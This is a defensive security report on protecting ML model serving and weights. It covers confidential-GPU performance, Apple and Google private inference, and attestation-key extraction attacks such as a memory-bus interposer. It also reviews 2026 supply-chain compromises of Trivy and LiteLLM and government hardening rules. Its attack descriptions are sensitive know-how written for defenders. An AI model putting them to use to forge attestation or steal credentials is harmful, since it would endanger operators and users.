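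Once the weights are on the GPU, very little data crosses the link, but the processor still sends the GPU a stream of small commands. Each command takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode, however little data it carries. If the server sends n commands to produce the next token for every request in a batch, each such step takes longer by roughly

n × 12 microseconds.

When vLLM handled eight requests at once with a 9-billion-parameter model, it sent about 185 commands per step. The predicted delay from that many commands was 2.2 milliseconds, and the measured delay was 2.28 milliseconds, on a step that normally takes 4.51. Larger batches spread the same delay over more tokens. Bundling the commands into one prepared sequence, called a CUDA graph, removes most of the delay.

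The 34% to 39% loss has a related cause. Standard server software normally copies each finished token back to the processor while the GPU works on the next one, but in confidential mode the GPU has to wait for the copy. Moving the copying to a separate worker thread cut the loss to under 1% in tests with a different model. The H100 results may also partly reflect unpatched software, though Wang and colleagues didn't trace the source of the slowdown.

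Using several GPUs adds a third source of overhead, encrypting the traffic between them, which software can't remove. The overhead depends on how much data the GPUs exchange. They exchange a lot when reading a prompt and little when writing an answer, so encryption slows requests with short answers most. It slows training throughout. For a 41-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs, each training step took 13% longer with 16-bit numbers and 24% longer with 8-bit ones.

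Training across several machines is harder still, because network cards can't read GPU memory directly in confidential mode. The data has to pass through the processor and its slow encrypted channel instead. The letter-sorting team's four-machine training job is therefore a poor candidate for confidential mode at present.

The team's serving job suits this kind of environment because it runs on a single GPU, so there is no traffic between GPUs to encrypt. Its answers are a few tokens long, so the time to the first token matters most. That time rose by 4% to 10% in the tests with the 120-billion-parameter model and full use of CUDA graphs. The team should still measure its own setup, since the same hardware can lose 1% or 39% of its performance.

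### Private inference at Apple and Google

A company that controls both the server and the users' devices can have the devices check the server. Apple has done this since 2024 with Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests too large for an iPhone. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the company publishes measurements of all the code on its servers in a public log that it can add to but not secretly change. An iPhone encrypts its request only to servers whose attested measurements match a release in the log. Apple also publishes the software images within 90 days so that outsiders can examine the code that was measured.

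The servers have no remote login, even for emergencies. Apple photographs their components at high resolution during manufacture and seals the servers with a tamper switch. Requests travel through another company's relay that hides the user's address, so an attacker who controls one server can't steer a particular person's requests to it.

The security firm Trail of Bits objected in *PCC* (2024) that Apple effectively owns the attestation keys, which limits the guarantee's value to users. A user who suspects Apple still has to rely on an assurance that Apple signed. Publishing the images makes cheating riskier for the company but doesn't remove its ability to sign.

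Apple's design changed in June 2026, when it began running some requests on NVIDIA GPUs in Google's data centers. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a system in which Intel's TDX and NVIDIA's confidential mode protect the data and Google's Titan security chip provides the machine's attestation. For any component that could leak user data, attestation depends on at least two independent manufacturers, so one stolen or misused key should not be enough to defeat it. Apple also records every Google machine in the system in a public-style, append-only ledger. Apple alone still decides which software its devices accept, and it was phasing in the protections over a summer preview. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) write in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that the two companies built an open-source version of the host software for outside inspection.

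Publishing the software has exposed one serious flaw. A researcher using Apple's public test environment found a mistake in the program that sets up each server. The mistake could let an attacker write files with full administrator rights. Apple paid $150,000 for the report, according to Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026). Matching a server's measurements against the log would not have revealed the flaw, because it was in Apple's genuine software.

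Google launched its own system, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes ordinary servers, protected by AMD's technology, and a hardened version of Google's AI chips, called TPUs. A server receives its keys only after it passes attestation, and phones communicate only with servers that hold such a key. Google publishes the digests of the server programs. Outsiders had less evidence to examine than with Apple's system, because Google checked the attestation internally and only planned to let experts inspect the evidence later. Google did hire a security company, NCC Group, to review the system. NCC Group (2025) lists 21 person-days on the architecture and 20 on the encryption and attestation code in the first part of a more detailed review. The work was a serious review of selected parts, but short for a system of this size.

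Google's 2025 design discarded users' data at the end of each session. In September 2026, Google announced a memory that persists across a user's devices (Pogorelec, 2026, *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users*). Stored data gives an attacker more to steal and more time to steal it, so protecting the stored data will matter as much as attestation.

Ordinary customers can rent similar hardware. Lugani and Narjala describe confidential machines with Blackwell GPUs, and free software that encrypts a prompt on the user's computer so that only an attested server can read it. In November 2026 Google added a confidential TPU system, TPU 8tx, for fine-tuning and running private models. *Google launches two new TPUs for long-context AI and hardware-level data security* (Williams, 2026) reports Google's statement that the protection barely reduces speed. That may well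 be true for suitable workloads, but the Blackwell results are a good reason to ask which workloads Google tested.

### Attacks on the attestation keys

Remote attestation depends on a secret signing key in each processor. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that extracts these keys. They placed a device called an interposer between a server's memory modules and their slots to record all data passing between them. They built the device from ordinary electronics for under $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025). Two similar attacks from the preceding weeks, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked on older DDR4 memory, while TEE.fail works on the DDR5 memory in current servers.

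The recorded data is encrypted, but in a way that leaks. For data d at memory address a, the processor stores

c = E(K, a, d),

where the key K stays the same while the machine runs. The same data at the same address therefore always gives the same result, and an observer can see when a value repeats. By watching this while the processor computed signatures, the researchers worked out secret keys from both Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, in some cases from fully updated machines that manufacturers' checks still rated as trustworthy. They also used stolen keys to pass NVIDIA's GPU attestation while running AI workloads with no protection at all.

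For the letter-sorting team, a forged report is worse than a leak from one machine. Someone with a stolen signing key can forge a report containing the measurements the team expects, and the key broker will then send the key that decrypts the weights to an unprotected computer. If the verifier checks only that a genuine chip signed the report, the attacker can use a key taken from any genuine server, including one they bought, without entering the team's data center.

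SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue a fix. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives as the reason that physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. AMD's documentation had excluded these attacks, but customers could easily have expected protection against them. Asad and Grunseid, for example, include people with physical access among those confidential computing keeps out.

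A real fix needs new processors, because the weakness is in the memory encryption hardware. *TEE Anchor* (2026), which explains this weakness, says that an earlier Intel design for personal computers resisted such attacks because its encryption changed with every write. It adds that machines in a well-guarded data center are harder to attack this way, since somebody has to install the interposer. That helps only if the verifier knows the machine is in one. Apple's ledger of Google's machines serves this purpose, and a smaller customer can ask its provider for a way to confirm that a given processor belongs to the provider's fleet.

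*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a later attack that needs no interposer. It uses only software to exploit flaws in the security processor of AMD's EPYC Milan chips and extract the secret from which each chip derives its attestation keys. The secret is fixed in the hardware, so a firmware update can't replace one that has leaked, and anyone who holds it can sign as if the chip had the latest firmware. Milan is an older generation, and a verifier can refuse it. The letter-sorting team should do so, and should release its key only to machines that its provider confirms as the provider's own.

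## What real incidents show

Attackers in the best-documented incidents of 2026 mostly used stolen tokens and keys, and did not need to forge a hardware report or break a hash function. In two cases, the owners already knew about the leak but had failed to revoke all the leaked credentials. In March, attackers turned the image scanner Trivy into a program that stole secrets. Users who had already pinned exact software versions escaped most of these attacks. Signatures helped less, and in October a company's own release system signed the attackers' malware.

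### The Trivy compromise

Aqua Security maintains Trivy, and many projects run it through a GitHub Action, a packaged step in their automated builds on GitHub. Projects usually specify the Action by a version tag. As with an image tag, anyone with write access to the Action's repository can point that tag to different code.

Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) traces the attack to late February, when intruders exploited a faulty setting in Trivy's automated builds and took a privileged access token. The Trivy team disclosed the intrusion on March 1 and replaced its credentials but missed some. On March 19 the attackers used the remaining access to point 76 of the Action's 77 version tags at malicious code. They did the same to all seven tags of a companion Action that installs the scanner. They then used a compromised service account to make the project's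 release automation publish a malicious version of the scanner, 0.69.4.

Users had little chance of noticing. The attackers copied the author, date and description of the change that each tag had originally pointed to. Their script stole secrets before running the normal scan, so the build still produced the expected report. The script searched for cloud credentials, SSH keys, Kubernetes tokens and registry passwords, which an attacker can use to compromise other projects.

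GitHub also showed an "Immutable" badge beside the poisoned tags, so the badge was poor evidence that a tag was safe. The attackers may have locked the releases after changing them. Aqua's advisory attributes the 77th tag's survival to GitHub's protection for immutable releases in one place, but in another it says the tag already pointed to the code the attackers were using as their base.

Aqua dates the containment of the attack to 20:38 UTC that evening, about three hours after it began. The official advisory, reproduced in Docker's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026), shows that some of the malicious code stayed available for longer:

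| Component | Time available |
|---|---|
| Scanner version 0.69.4 | About 3 hours |
| Companion Action for installing Trivy | About 4 hours |
| Main Trivy Action | About 12 hours |
| Docker Hub images 0.69.5 and 0.69.6 | About 10 hours, from March 22 |

The two Docker images showed that the attackers had regained access after the first cleanup. Neither image had a matching release or tag on GitHub, according to a message on Openwall's open-source security mailing list (Openwall, 2026).

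NHS Digital (2026), the technology body of England's health service, relayed advice to treat any build that had run an affected component as fully compromised and to replace all of its secrets. This was a small job for some organizations. The Apache Software Foundation's *Trivy Security Incident* (2026) reports that only a few of the foundation's projects used the Action.

Aqua found no sign that its commercial products were affected. It has an interest in saying so, but its explanation is plausible. The commercial version deliberately lags behind the open-source one and adds new code only after a security review, so version 0.69.4 never reached it.

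A scanner needs to read an image and download a list of known flaws, but it doesn't need the password that uploads the finished image, or cloud keys. If the letter-sorting team runs its scanner in a separate job that holds no secrets, a poisoned scanner can still give a false result, but there will be much less for it to steal.

### From Trivy to LiteLLM

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that lets a program reach language models from many companies through one interface. Such a gateway often holds a key for every model provider its owner uses, which makes it an attractive target. LiteLLM's developers ran Trivy in their builds, and their *Security Update* (2026) says they believe the compromise started there.

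Starting at 10:39 UTC on March 24, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public site from which Python's installer fetches packages. They uploaded the files directly, bypassing LiteLLM's build system, so the malware never appeared in the public source code and nobody could have found it there. Both versions collected passwords, cloud credentials and Kubernetes tokens and sent them to a domain that looked like one of LiteLLM's own.

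According to LiteLLM's notice, the packages were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI runs the servers, and its time also fits the download count better. At LiteLLM's usual rate of roughly 1,700 installs a minute, there would have been only about 68,000 in 40 minutes.

PyPI used the same rate to estimate how many installations had no fixed version and simply took the newest one:

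119,000 / (152 minutes × 1,700 per minute) ≈ 0.46.

PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations during the attack received the malware. The estimate is rough because it relies on a weekly average, and the install rate on a Tuesday morning may be higher or lower. The number of downloads also overstates the number of victims, since one company's build machines can fetch the same package hundreds of times a day. Still, the estimate suggests that more than half of the installations avoided the malware because somebody had specified an older version.

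### The image that escaped in March

Customers who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image were not affected. This is the nearest thing to a natural experiment on pinning, because users got the same product by two routes on the same day, and only one route carried the malware.

According to LiteLLM's notice, the image was unaffected because its build recipe pins dependencies and it does not rely on the compromised PyPI packages. The second reason might have been enough. If the image takes LiteLLM's code from the company's repository, a malicious LiteLLM upload to PyPI can't get into it, whether or not the other dependencies are pinned.

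LiteLLM may also not have published a new image that day for the attackers to poison. When it checked its past releases, it listed clean packages up to version 1.82.6 but clean images only up to 1.82.3. The attackers had a credential for PyPI, but nothing in LiteLLM's account suggests that they also had one for the image registry. If they had, pinning the image's dependencies would not have protected anyone who downloaded the image by tag.

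Comparing pinned and unpinned installations of the package probably gives better evidence, because both groups of users were fetching the same package from the same site during the same hours. People who pin versions are likely to be more careful in other ways, so they weren't a random sample, but that care would not have changed which file the installer fetched.

### The second LiteLLM compromise

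After March, LiteLLM stopped releasing software for a week and rebuilt its release system. LiteLLM's *v1.83.0* describes isolated build environments and short-lived credentials. The company also began signing its Docker images. On October 21, attackers took over the new system.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a mistake in May, when a developer published a configuration file containing the master key to an internal platform for running AI agents. The company noticed, removed the file and listed the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it. On October 10 an attacker used the key to enter the platform and found a GitHub token there. The token belonged to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organization and carried all of that person's permissions, although the platform only needed to propose code changes.

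The attacker used this token to obtain two engineers' tokens, then tried to make the release system fetch its source from a malicious repository. They proposed the change through the normal process, but it was not approved, so they used the owner's token to switch off the restriction.

A release normally needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. That same week, the company had relaxed the rule so that any two engineers could start and approve a release, and the attacker was able to do both. Jensen and Wang concede that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the stricter rule too, though with more risk of someone noticing. The letter-sorting team also relies on a colleague's approval before it releases new weights. Requiring two accounts protects well against one stolen password, but not against an attacker who has stolen several.

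The malicious LiteLLM version 1.107.0 went to PyPI and to the project's image registries. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the tags "latest", "main-latest" and "main-stable" all pointed to malicious images until 14:20 UTC, more than two and a half hours after the release. The official image had been the safe choice in March, but this time it was one way to get infected. Anyone who had pinned an earlier image by digest was safe both times.

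LiteLLM (2026) acknowledges that its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malware. The company replaced its signing key two days later and in November moved to signing without a stored key. That change would probably not have helped in October, because the signature request came from the real release system.

Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports Wiz's estimate that the package was downloaded about 49,000 times. It was available for about 104 minutes, which works out to about 470 downloads a minute, compared with about 780 in March. More users may have pinned their versions since March, but LiteLLM's popularity may also have changed, and Wiz and PyPI may count downloads differently. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they could use.

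### The NHN Cloud breach

The Trivy and LiteLLM attackers got in through software that victims chose to install. In a breach that the South Korean provider NHN Cloud disclosed on December 6, 2026, attackers instead used flaws in NVIDIA's GPU driver to enter containers at the country's national AI data center, then reached hypervisors. Before that disclosure, nearly all public evidence of attacks through GPU drivers had come from researchers.

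ThreatRoundup noted that NHN Cloud has not identified the flaws, so outsiders can't tell whether they were among the 98 that NVIDIA disclosed on September 30. If they were, a prompt update would have fixed them, and the main lesson would be that large GPU clusters install driver updates slowly. If NVIDIA had no fix available, only a stronger boundary or separate hardware for each customer could have helped.

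It also matters whether the flawed driver was running on a shared host or inside a virtual machine. From inside a virtual machine, the attacker would have needed a second flaw or a stolen administrator credential to reach the hypervisor. A short description such as "reached hypervisors" fits either case, so the breach is not yet evidence that virtual machines failed to contain an attack. First accounts of a breach tend to change. For example, LiteLLM's early updates in October contained assumptions that the company later withdrew.

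### Three earlier attacks

The attacks of 2026 had precedents in machine learning. In December 2022, somebody registered a package called torchtriton on PyPI. PyTorch's nightly test versions depended on a package with the same name hosted on PyTorch's own server, but Python's installer downloaded the PyPI copy instead. For about five days over Christmas, people who installed the nightly version on Linux also got a program that copied files such as SSH keys from their home directories.

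ShadowRay is a name for attacks on the job-distribution program Ray. In March 2024, the security company Oligo reported that attackers had been submitting their own jobs to Ray clusters that owners had left open to the internet. The attackers used the clusters to mine cryptocurrency and stole credentials from them. They didn't have to plant any software first, because Ray is designed to accept jobs.

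In December 2024 attackers published four versions of Ultralytics, a popular package for recognizing objects in images, containing malware that mined cryptocurrency. PyPI later analyzed the attack. The attackers got into the project's automated builds through a carelessly configured workflow and a shared cache, much as others did at TanStack in 2026, so the first two malicious versions came from the project's genuine release process. Days later, they uploaded two more with an old PyPI token that the project had not revoked.

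### Which controls would have worked

The table gives a hindsight judgement of whether each control would have prevented the main harm to a user who already had it in place. "Pinned hashes" means the user named every outside component by its exact hash. "In principle" means the check would have caught the attack if the project had published something to check, but at the time it had not.

| Incident | Pinned hashes | Signature checks | Provenance checks | Vulnerability scan | Outbound network limits | Stronger isolation |
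|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| torchtriton, 2022 | Yes | In principle | In principle | No | Partly | Partly |
| ShadowRay, from 2023 | No | No | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Ultralytics, 2024 | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | No |
| Trivy, March 2026 | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Yes | In principle | In principle | No | Yes | No |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Yes | No | Unclear | No | Yes | No |
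| NHN Cloud, December 2026 | No | No | No | No | No | Unclear |

Five of the attacks delivered malicious code as a new version, a moved tag or a substitute package. None of these can change a file whose hash the user has already pinned. But pinning has to cover everything, including whatever a pinned component downloads. A pinned Action that fetches the newest scanner on each run would not have been safe. Pinning would not have stopped the ShadowRay or NHN Cloud attacks, which exploited genuine software.

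Everyone updates eventually, and a user who updated at the wrong moment would have pinned the malware. PyPI therefore recommends setting the installer to ignore packages less than, say, three days old. That delay would have avoided every malicious version in the Trivy and LiteLLM attacks, since none lasted longer than about 12 hours, but it would not have been enough for torchtriton.

Whether a signature check would have detected an attack depended on how far into the project the attackers got. Trivy's original changes carried GitHub's signature and the forged ones had none, so a check would have caught the moved tags. But Trivy version 0.69.4 came from the project's own automation, so any signature added there would have been genuine. With Ultralytics, a check would have accepted the first two malicious versions and rejected the later two. A check requiring the release system's signature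 would have rejected the March versions of LiteLLM, but LiteLLM did not yet publish such signatures, and neither did PyTorch for its dependency in 2022. In the October incident, the signature was valid. The NHN Cloud and ShadowRay incidents required no forgery.

**Provenance** records would have had similar results in most of the incidents. They would have exposed the two Trivy images that had no matching release, although Aqua was still only planning to introduce such records after the attack. In the October LiteLLM incident, the attacker changed an instruction inside the genuine release repository, so a record naming only the builder and repository could have been accurate without revealing the attack. A complete list of the sources fetched during the build would have shown the malicious one.

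Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, compared the October package with the public source code and found five files that differed from the closest public version. In four of them, the difference was a harmless line that LiteLLM's legitimate releases also contain, so an automatic alarm for mismatches would have been hard to use.

**Vulnerability scans** look for published flaws, which don't include new malware. Trivy's compromise got a CVE number only after the attack, when the urgent task was to replace stolen secrets. NHN Cloud's problem was in the driver, which an image scan does not cover. Ray is the partial exception because its flaw has a CVE number, but the entry is disputed, so a scanner or a busy engineer might well have passed over it.

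**Outbound limits** would have let the malware run but often kept it from sending anything useful out. A LiteLLM server needs to contact only a short list of model providers, which would not have included the attackers' lookalike domains. The Ultralytics malware had to reach other machines to make any money. The Trivy malware could also publish the stolen data in a new repository on the victim's own GitHub account if it found a sufficiently powerful token. An ordinary list of permitted addresses would not have stopped this, because builds on GitHub have to reach GitHub. Torchtriton sent data out inside domain name lookups, which many network rules allow. ShadowRay's attackers would have found it harder to mine cryptocurrency, but they could still have read results through the interface they came in by. At NHN Cloud, network rules would not have stopped an attack on the driver, and an intruder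 who controls a host can usually change the rules applied there.

These limits are practical for a server. They are much rarer on developers' laptops, where many people install packages like LiteLLM.

**Isolation** did little in these cases because the malware ran in the same place as the secrets. GitHub already runs each build on its hosted service in a fresh virtual machine, and the Trivy malware read the secrets inside it. A LiteLLM gateway needs its provider keys however well the operator isolates it from the host, and a Ray job can use whatever access the cluster has given it. The Ultralytics malware could mine cryptocurrency inside a virtual machine, though a limit on processor time would have reduced the cost. Even an ordinary container would have helped against torchtriton if it had no access to the developer's home directory. Stronger isolation might have been decisive only in the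 NHN Cloud incident, but too little is public to tell.

The most common mistake, which no column covers, is leaving a credential active when it should have been cancelled. Attackers used such a credential against Trivy, Ultralytics and LiteLLM (in October). In two of those cases, the owners had found the original leak and believed they had dealt with it. Cancelling every credential that a leak might have exposed is tedious and can break working systems, so people try to replace only the ones they know about. After the October attack, LiteLLM decided to cancel every token for every internal system and outside platform it uses. The Trivy team needed to do the same on March 1.

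### Attacks that nobody reports

Seven incidents are far too few for percentages, and the sample is biased toward successful attacks because those are the ones people write about. When an admission policy refuses a tampered image, the attempt is usually only logged.

Public incident reports make a good control look worse than it is because they leave out the attacks it stops. Suppose attackers try to put 100 unauthorized images on clusters that check signatures. The check stops 95, and five get through with valid signatures because the attackers have taken over the signing system. Only those five lead to public reports, so someone who read all the reports would conclude that signature checks never work. To measure the benefit, researchers would need to know how many attacks were attempted on clusters with and without the check, and nobody publishes those numbers.

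A few blocked attempts do become public by accident. LiteLLM's attacker first tried to change the release system through a normal proposal, which the approval rule blocked. We know this only because the next attempt succeeded and the company investigated. In May, LiteLLM also published a notice saying that the malicious Mistral package released during the TanStack attack had not affected it, because it contacts Mistral's models directly over the web and has never installed Mistral's package. The benefit of leaving out a dependency is rarely reported, since most companies have no reason to announce that they didn't install something.

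Successful attacks are underreported too. When Martin wrote, five days after the October release, no organization had publicly confirmed a breach through it, although the attackers were already trying stolen credentials. Malware in a popular package is also easier to discover than most attacks, because thousands of people download the package and some of them examine its code. PyPI received 13 reports about LiteLLM in March. If an attacker uses a stolen password to copy one company's model weights, there may be no one who notices and reports it, so such thefts are probably more common than the public cases suggest.

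## What official guidance requires and how far practice follows

Official documents recommend many of the controls that would have limited the attacks of 2026, but few organizations have to follow them. If the letter-sorting team works for a private company in the US, most of these documents are only advice. The team has to follow US government rules if it sells its service to federal agencies, and a separate law if it sells software in the European Union. There is much less evidence about how many teams sign images or check signatures.

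### Advice from the NSA and NIST

The US National Security Agency wrote *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) with CISA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of four allied countries. It is for organizations that use their own machines or a private cloud to run models somebody else developed.

The guidance recommends running models in hardened containers or virtual machines, limiting network access with allowlists, and using signatures and checksums to confirm the origin and integrity of every artifact. Before an imported model enters the organization's main environment, staff should inspect it in a separate "secure development zone", using approved scanners for malicious model code where they exist. Access to the model weights should require two people.

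The guidance does not define a hardened container, so two teams could follow it and have very different protection. It also suggests encrypting safetensors files to protect their integrity. Many encryption methods hide data without revealing whether someone has altered it, so a team using one of them would still need a hash or a signature to detect changes. None of this is mandatory, and CISA's *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely* only "encourages" organizations to apply it.

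NIST's container guide, by Souppaya and colleagues, is also advisory. It was published in 2017, before Sigstore and SLSA existed, and Chainguard's *Understanding NIST's latest updates on container image security* reports that NIST had no plans to update it.

NIST is writing "overlays" for AI. Each overlay selects controls from NIST's general security catalogue and adapts them to one kind of system. Progress has been slow, and the latest text listed in NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* is a discussion draft from January 2026. The draft, NIST (2026), covers using and fine-tuning predictive AI, which would probably include a model that sorts letters. A companion document, the Cyber AI Profile, extends supply-chain checks to the origin and integrity of data, according to the National Law Review.

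### FedRAMP's new deadlines

FedRAMP turned some of NIST's advice into requirements for the cloud services that US agencies use. FedRAMP (2021) based its list of risks, such as poisoned registries and untracked containers, on NIST's container guide. The rules, which are preserved in FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Scanning*, allowed only hardened images whose settings an independent assessor had validated. Providers had to scan each image before deployment and at least once every 30 days afterward. They also needed a mechanism, much like an admission policy, to keep noncompliant containers out of production.

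FedRAMP marked those rules as legacy material on June 24, 2026. Two weeks earlier, CISA (2026) had ordered federal civilian agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and defer the others, partly because AI may shorten the time between a patch and an attack. FedRAMP (2026) then called monthly scanning "insufficient" and moved up the start of its replacement rules from June 2027 to December 7, 2026. Services that don't follow the new rules by March 7, 2027 will lose their certification.

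FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) bases its new deadlines on how much a flaw could harm agencies, whether attackers are likely to exploit it and whether they can reach it from the internet. Class C corresponds to the old Moderate tier and Class D to High, according to Knox Systems' *Knox's FedRAMP 20x Vulnerability Management Rubric*.

| Class and harm rating | Likely exploitable and reachable | Likely exploitable, not reachable | Not likely exploitable |
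|---|---|---|---|
| Class C, rating 5 | 2 days | 4 days | 16 days |
| Class C, rating 4 | 4 days | 8 days | 64 days |
| Class C, rating 2 | 48 days | 128 days | 192 days |
| Class D, rating 5 | 12 hours | 1 day | 8 days |
| Class D, rating 4 | 2 days | 8 days | 32 days |
| Class D, rating 2 | 24 days | 96 days | 192 days |

Suppose the letter-sorting service had a Class C certification and a scan found a flaw in vLLM that strangers could exploit, with a harm rating of 4. The team would have five days to evaluate the flaw and four more to act, for a total of nine days after the scan. It could meet the deadline without updating vLLM by blocking the requests that trigger the flaw, if that lowered the harm rating.

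Providers "must" detect and manage vulnerabilities, but the rules say only that they "should" meet the deadlines in the table, which leaves some room for exceptions. The rules also treat a failure of the scanning process as a vulnerability, so a provider can't ignore a scanner that crashes on a 17 GB training image. The rules have no separate section on containers and do not repeat the old requirement to use only hardened images.

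CISA's order relies partly on its list of exploited flaws, which was still missing the Ray flaw in October. FedRAMP's rules are stricter on this point, requiring providers to judge for themselves whether a flaw is likely exploitable and to assume that attackers can automate the attack unless they have evidence otherwise. A provider with Ray open to the internet should therefore face a short deadline even if CISA hasn't listed the flaw.

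CISA's order doesn't apply to contractors, but it directs agencies to review their contracts with them, according to *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). The order doesn't cover the military either.

### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU. As adopted in 2024, it requires manufacturers to start reporting actively exploited flaws in their products on September 11, 2026, with a first warning within 24 hours. From December 11, 2027, when most other duties start, manufacturers must also deliver products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, provide security updates and keep an SBOM. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

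A company that sells a serving image would normally have to comply, but the letter-sorting team would not have to if it only runs the server for its own employer. Open-source projects with no commercial activity are largely exempt. The SBOM only has to cover top-level dependencies, so a minimal one would have missed Log4j in programs where it was many layers down in the dependency tree.

### Iron Bank from submission to monitoring

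Iron Bank, the US Defense Department's image registry, has more than 1,000 images and publishes its procedure in unusual detail. Iron Bank's *Getting Started* and *Understanding the Pipeline* describe roughly these steps:

1. A contributor fills in a form, and the Iron Bank team creates a repository for the image.
2. The contributor writes a Dockerfile that starts from an image already in Iron Bank, and lists every outside file with its checksum. The container must run as an ordinary user unless the contributor can justify root.
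3. An automated pipeline downloads the files, compares the checksums and builds the image without general internet access.
4. The pipeline scans the image for known flaws, malware and unsafe settings.
5. The contributor fixes what they can and explains each remaining finding in writing.
6. The Iron Bank team reviews the explanations and merges the project. The pipeline then signs the image and publishes it with an SBOM.
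7. Iron Bank keeps monitoring the image, and new findings go back to the contributor.

Iron Bank's *Justifications* lists ten kinds of explanation for step 5. In one example, a scanner confused a JavaScript cookie library with a Rust package. In another, a flaw affected only SSH servers, and the program did not run one. Other explanations are for real flaws that have no fix yet, so a "justified" finding can still be a flaw that an attacker could exploit.

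The time limits and tolerances come from Iron Bank's *Acceptance Baseline Criteria*:

| Severity | Explain within | Mitigate or fix within | Findings tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 5 days | 15 days | 1 |
| High | 10 days | 35 days | 4 |
| Medium | 30 days | 180 days | No number given |
| Low | 60 days | 360 days | No number given |

This can be a lot of work. One automated notice, *chore(findings): security-compass/sd-elements/mod_wsgi*, listed 130 new findings for a single image, though at least one flaw appears more than once.

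An image can be in Iron Bank without having met these criteria. Iron Bank's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that it "does not authorize or approve containers at this time". Iron Bank supplies evidence, and each military program decides whether to accept the image. According to Iron Bank's *ABC/ORAs*, updates appear as soon as the pipeline succeeds, before anyone has to explain the new findings. Images that later miss the criteria get a "Non-Compliant" label but stay available. According to Iron Bank's *Overview*, only images in Big Bang, the department's standard set of cluster software, need a full review before publication.

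Publishing first is reasonable, because holding back an update until the paperwork is done would leave users on an older version with known flaws. But a cluster that accepts any image from Iron Bank may start one that has failed. Its admission policy should check the image's status as well as the registry's name.

The checksums and network limits would help against some of the 2026 attacks, but the build can still fetch Python packages from PyPI through a proxy. An image built with the newest LiteLLM on the morning of March 24 could have included the malware.

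Some details don't suit machine learning well. The size limit is 20 GB, and the median training image that Jebari and colleagues built was 17.25 GB. Iron Bank also generally builds and scans images without testing them, so a GPU image could pass and then fail to find its CUDA libraries when it runs.

Iron Bank's *Verified Publisher Program*, an invitation-only trial, lets some vendors skip the build. The pipeline instead scans a finished image from the vendor's own registry, so Iron Bank can't confirm which source code the image came from. One entry in the program's sample configuration fetches the vendor's image by the tag "latest" instead of a digest.

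### How many teams sign and verify

The clearest published figure on signature checking is for Docker Content Trust, a system from 2015. Docker (2025) reported that fewer than 0.05% of Docker Hub downloads used it. Docker (2026) repeated the figure and set the system's final shutdown for December 8, 2026.

Docker explains that nobody maintains the underlying software any more and that publishers have moved to Sigstore and a similar tool called Notation. Docker also could not easily replace the old system's certificates that began to expire in August 2025, because its program stored certificates on users' machines and never refreshed them. Microsoft is retiring the same system from its registry service and is due to remove it completely in March 2028.

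The 0.05% figure is a poor measure of signing in general because it counts downloads that used one old tool, not signed images, and leaves out everyone who checks Sigstore signatures. Docker doesn't state what period the figure covers. Still, the figure suggests that very few people turn on a check that is off by default. The quickest fix Docker offers affected users is to switch the check off, so some of the few who verified signatures may stop.

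Iron Bank and NVIDIA sign all their images, but signed models are much rarer. It is unclear how many users verify the signatures, and public surveys that ask machine-learning teams about verification are hard to find. A useful survey would ask whether a team's cluster rejects unsigned images, because a team that signs its images but never verifies signatures could truthfully answer that it "uses signing".

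Images that meet government hardening baselines are also a small part of the market. NVIDIA's *Hardened & Minimal Containers* describes containers validated against the Defense Department's checklist for Ubuntu. Only 11 entries in NVIDIA's catalog, including PyTorch and the Triton server, were labeled as hardened this way.

### The dispute over compliance

Critics argue that rules based on CVE counts reward clean reports over safer systems. Iron Bank's limits allow one critical flaw, even if outsiders can reach it, but not two, even if both are in code that never runs. Suppliers respond to such limits by advertising lower counts. RapidFort's *Iron Bank*, for example, promotes a trial of 25 hardened images by citing CVE counts 60% to 80% lower, but the experiments on debloating give good reason to doubt that risk falls by the same amount.

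Configuration scores can mislead too. A sample report in Docker's *Accelerating FedRAMP Compliance with Docker Hardened Images* gives an image 100 out of 100, but the score covers only 91 of the 198 checks. The image passed those 91, and the other 107 did not apply. Docker wrote the checklist itself because the government has none specific to containers, and based it on general requirements for operating systems. Many of those requirements make no sense for a container, so leaving them out of the score isn't dishonest.

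Iron Bank's *ABC/ORAs Update* reports that Iron Bank dropped two measures from its risk score because they penalized images in a way it had not intended. One counted findings that contributors had recently closed, which may have penalized images with few flaws because they had few findings to close.

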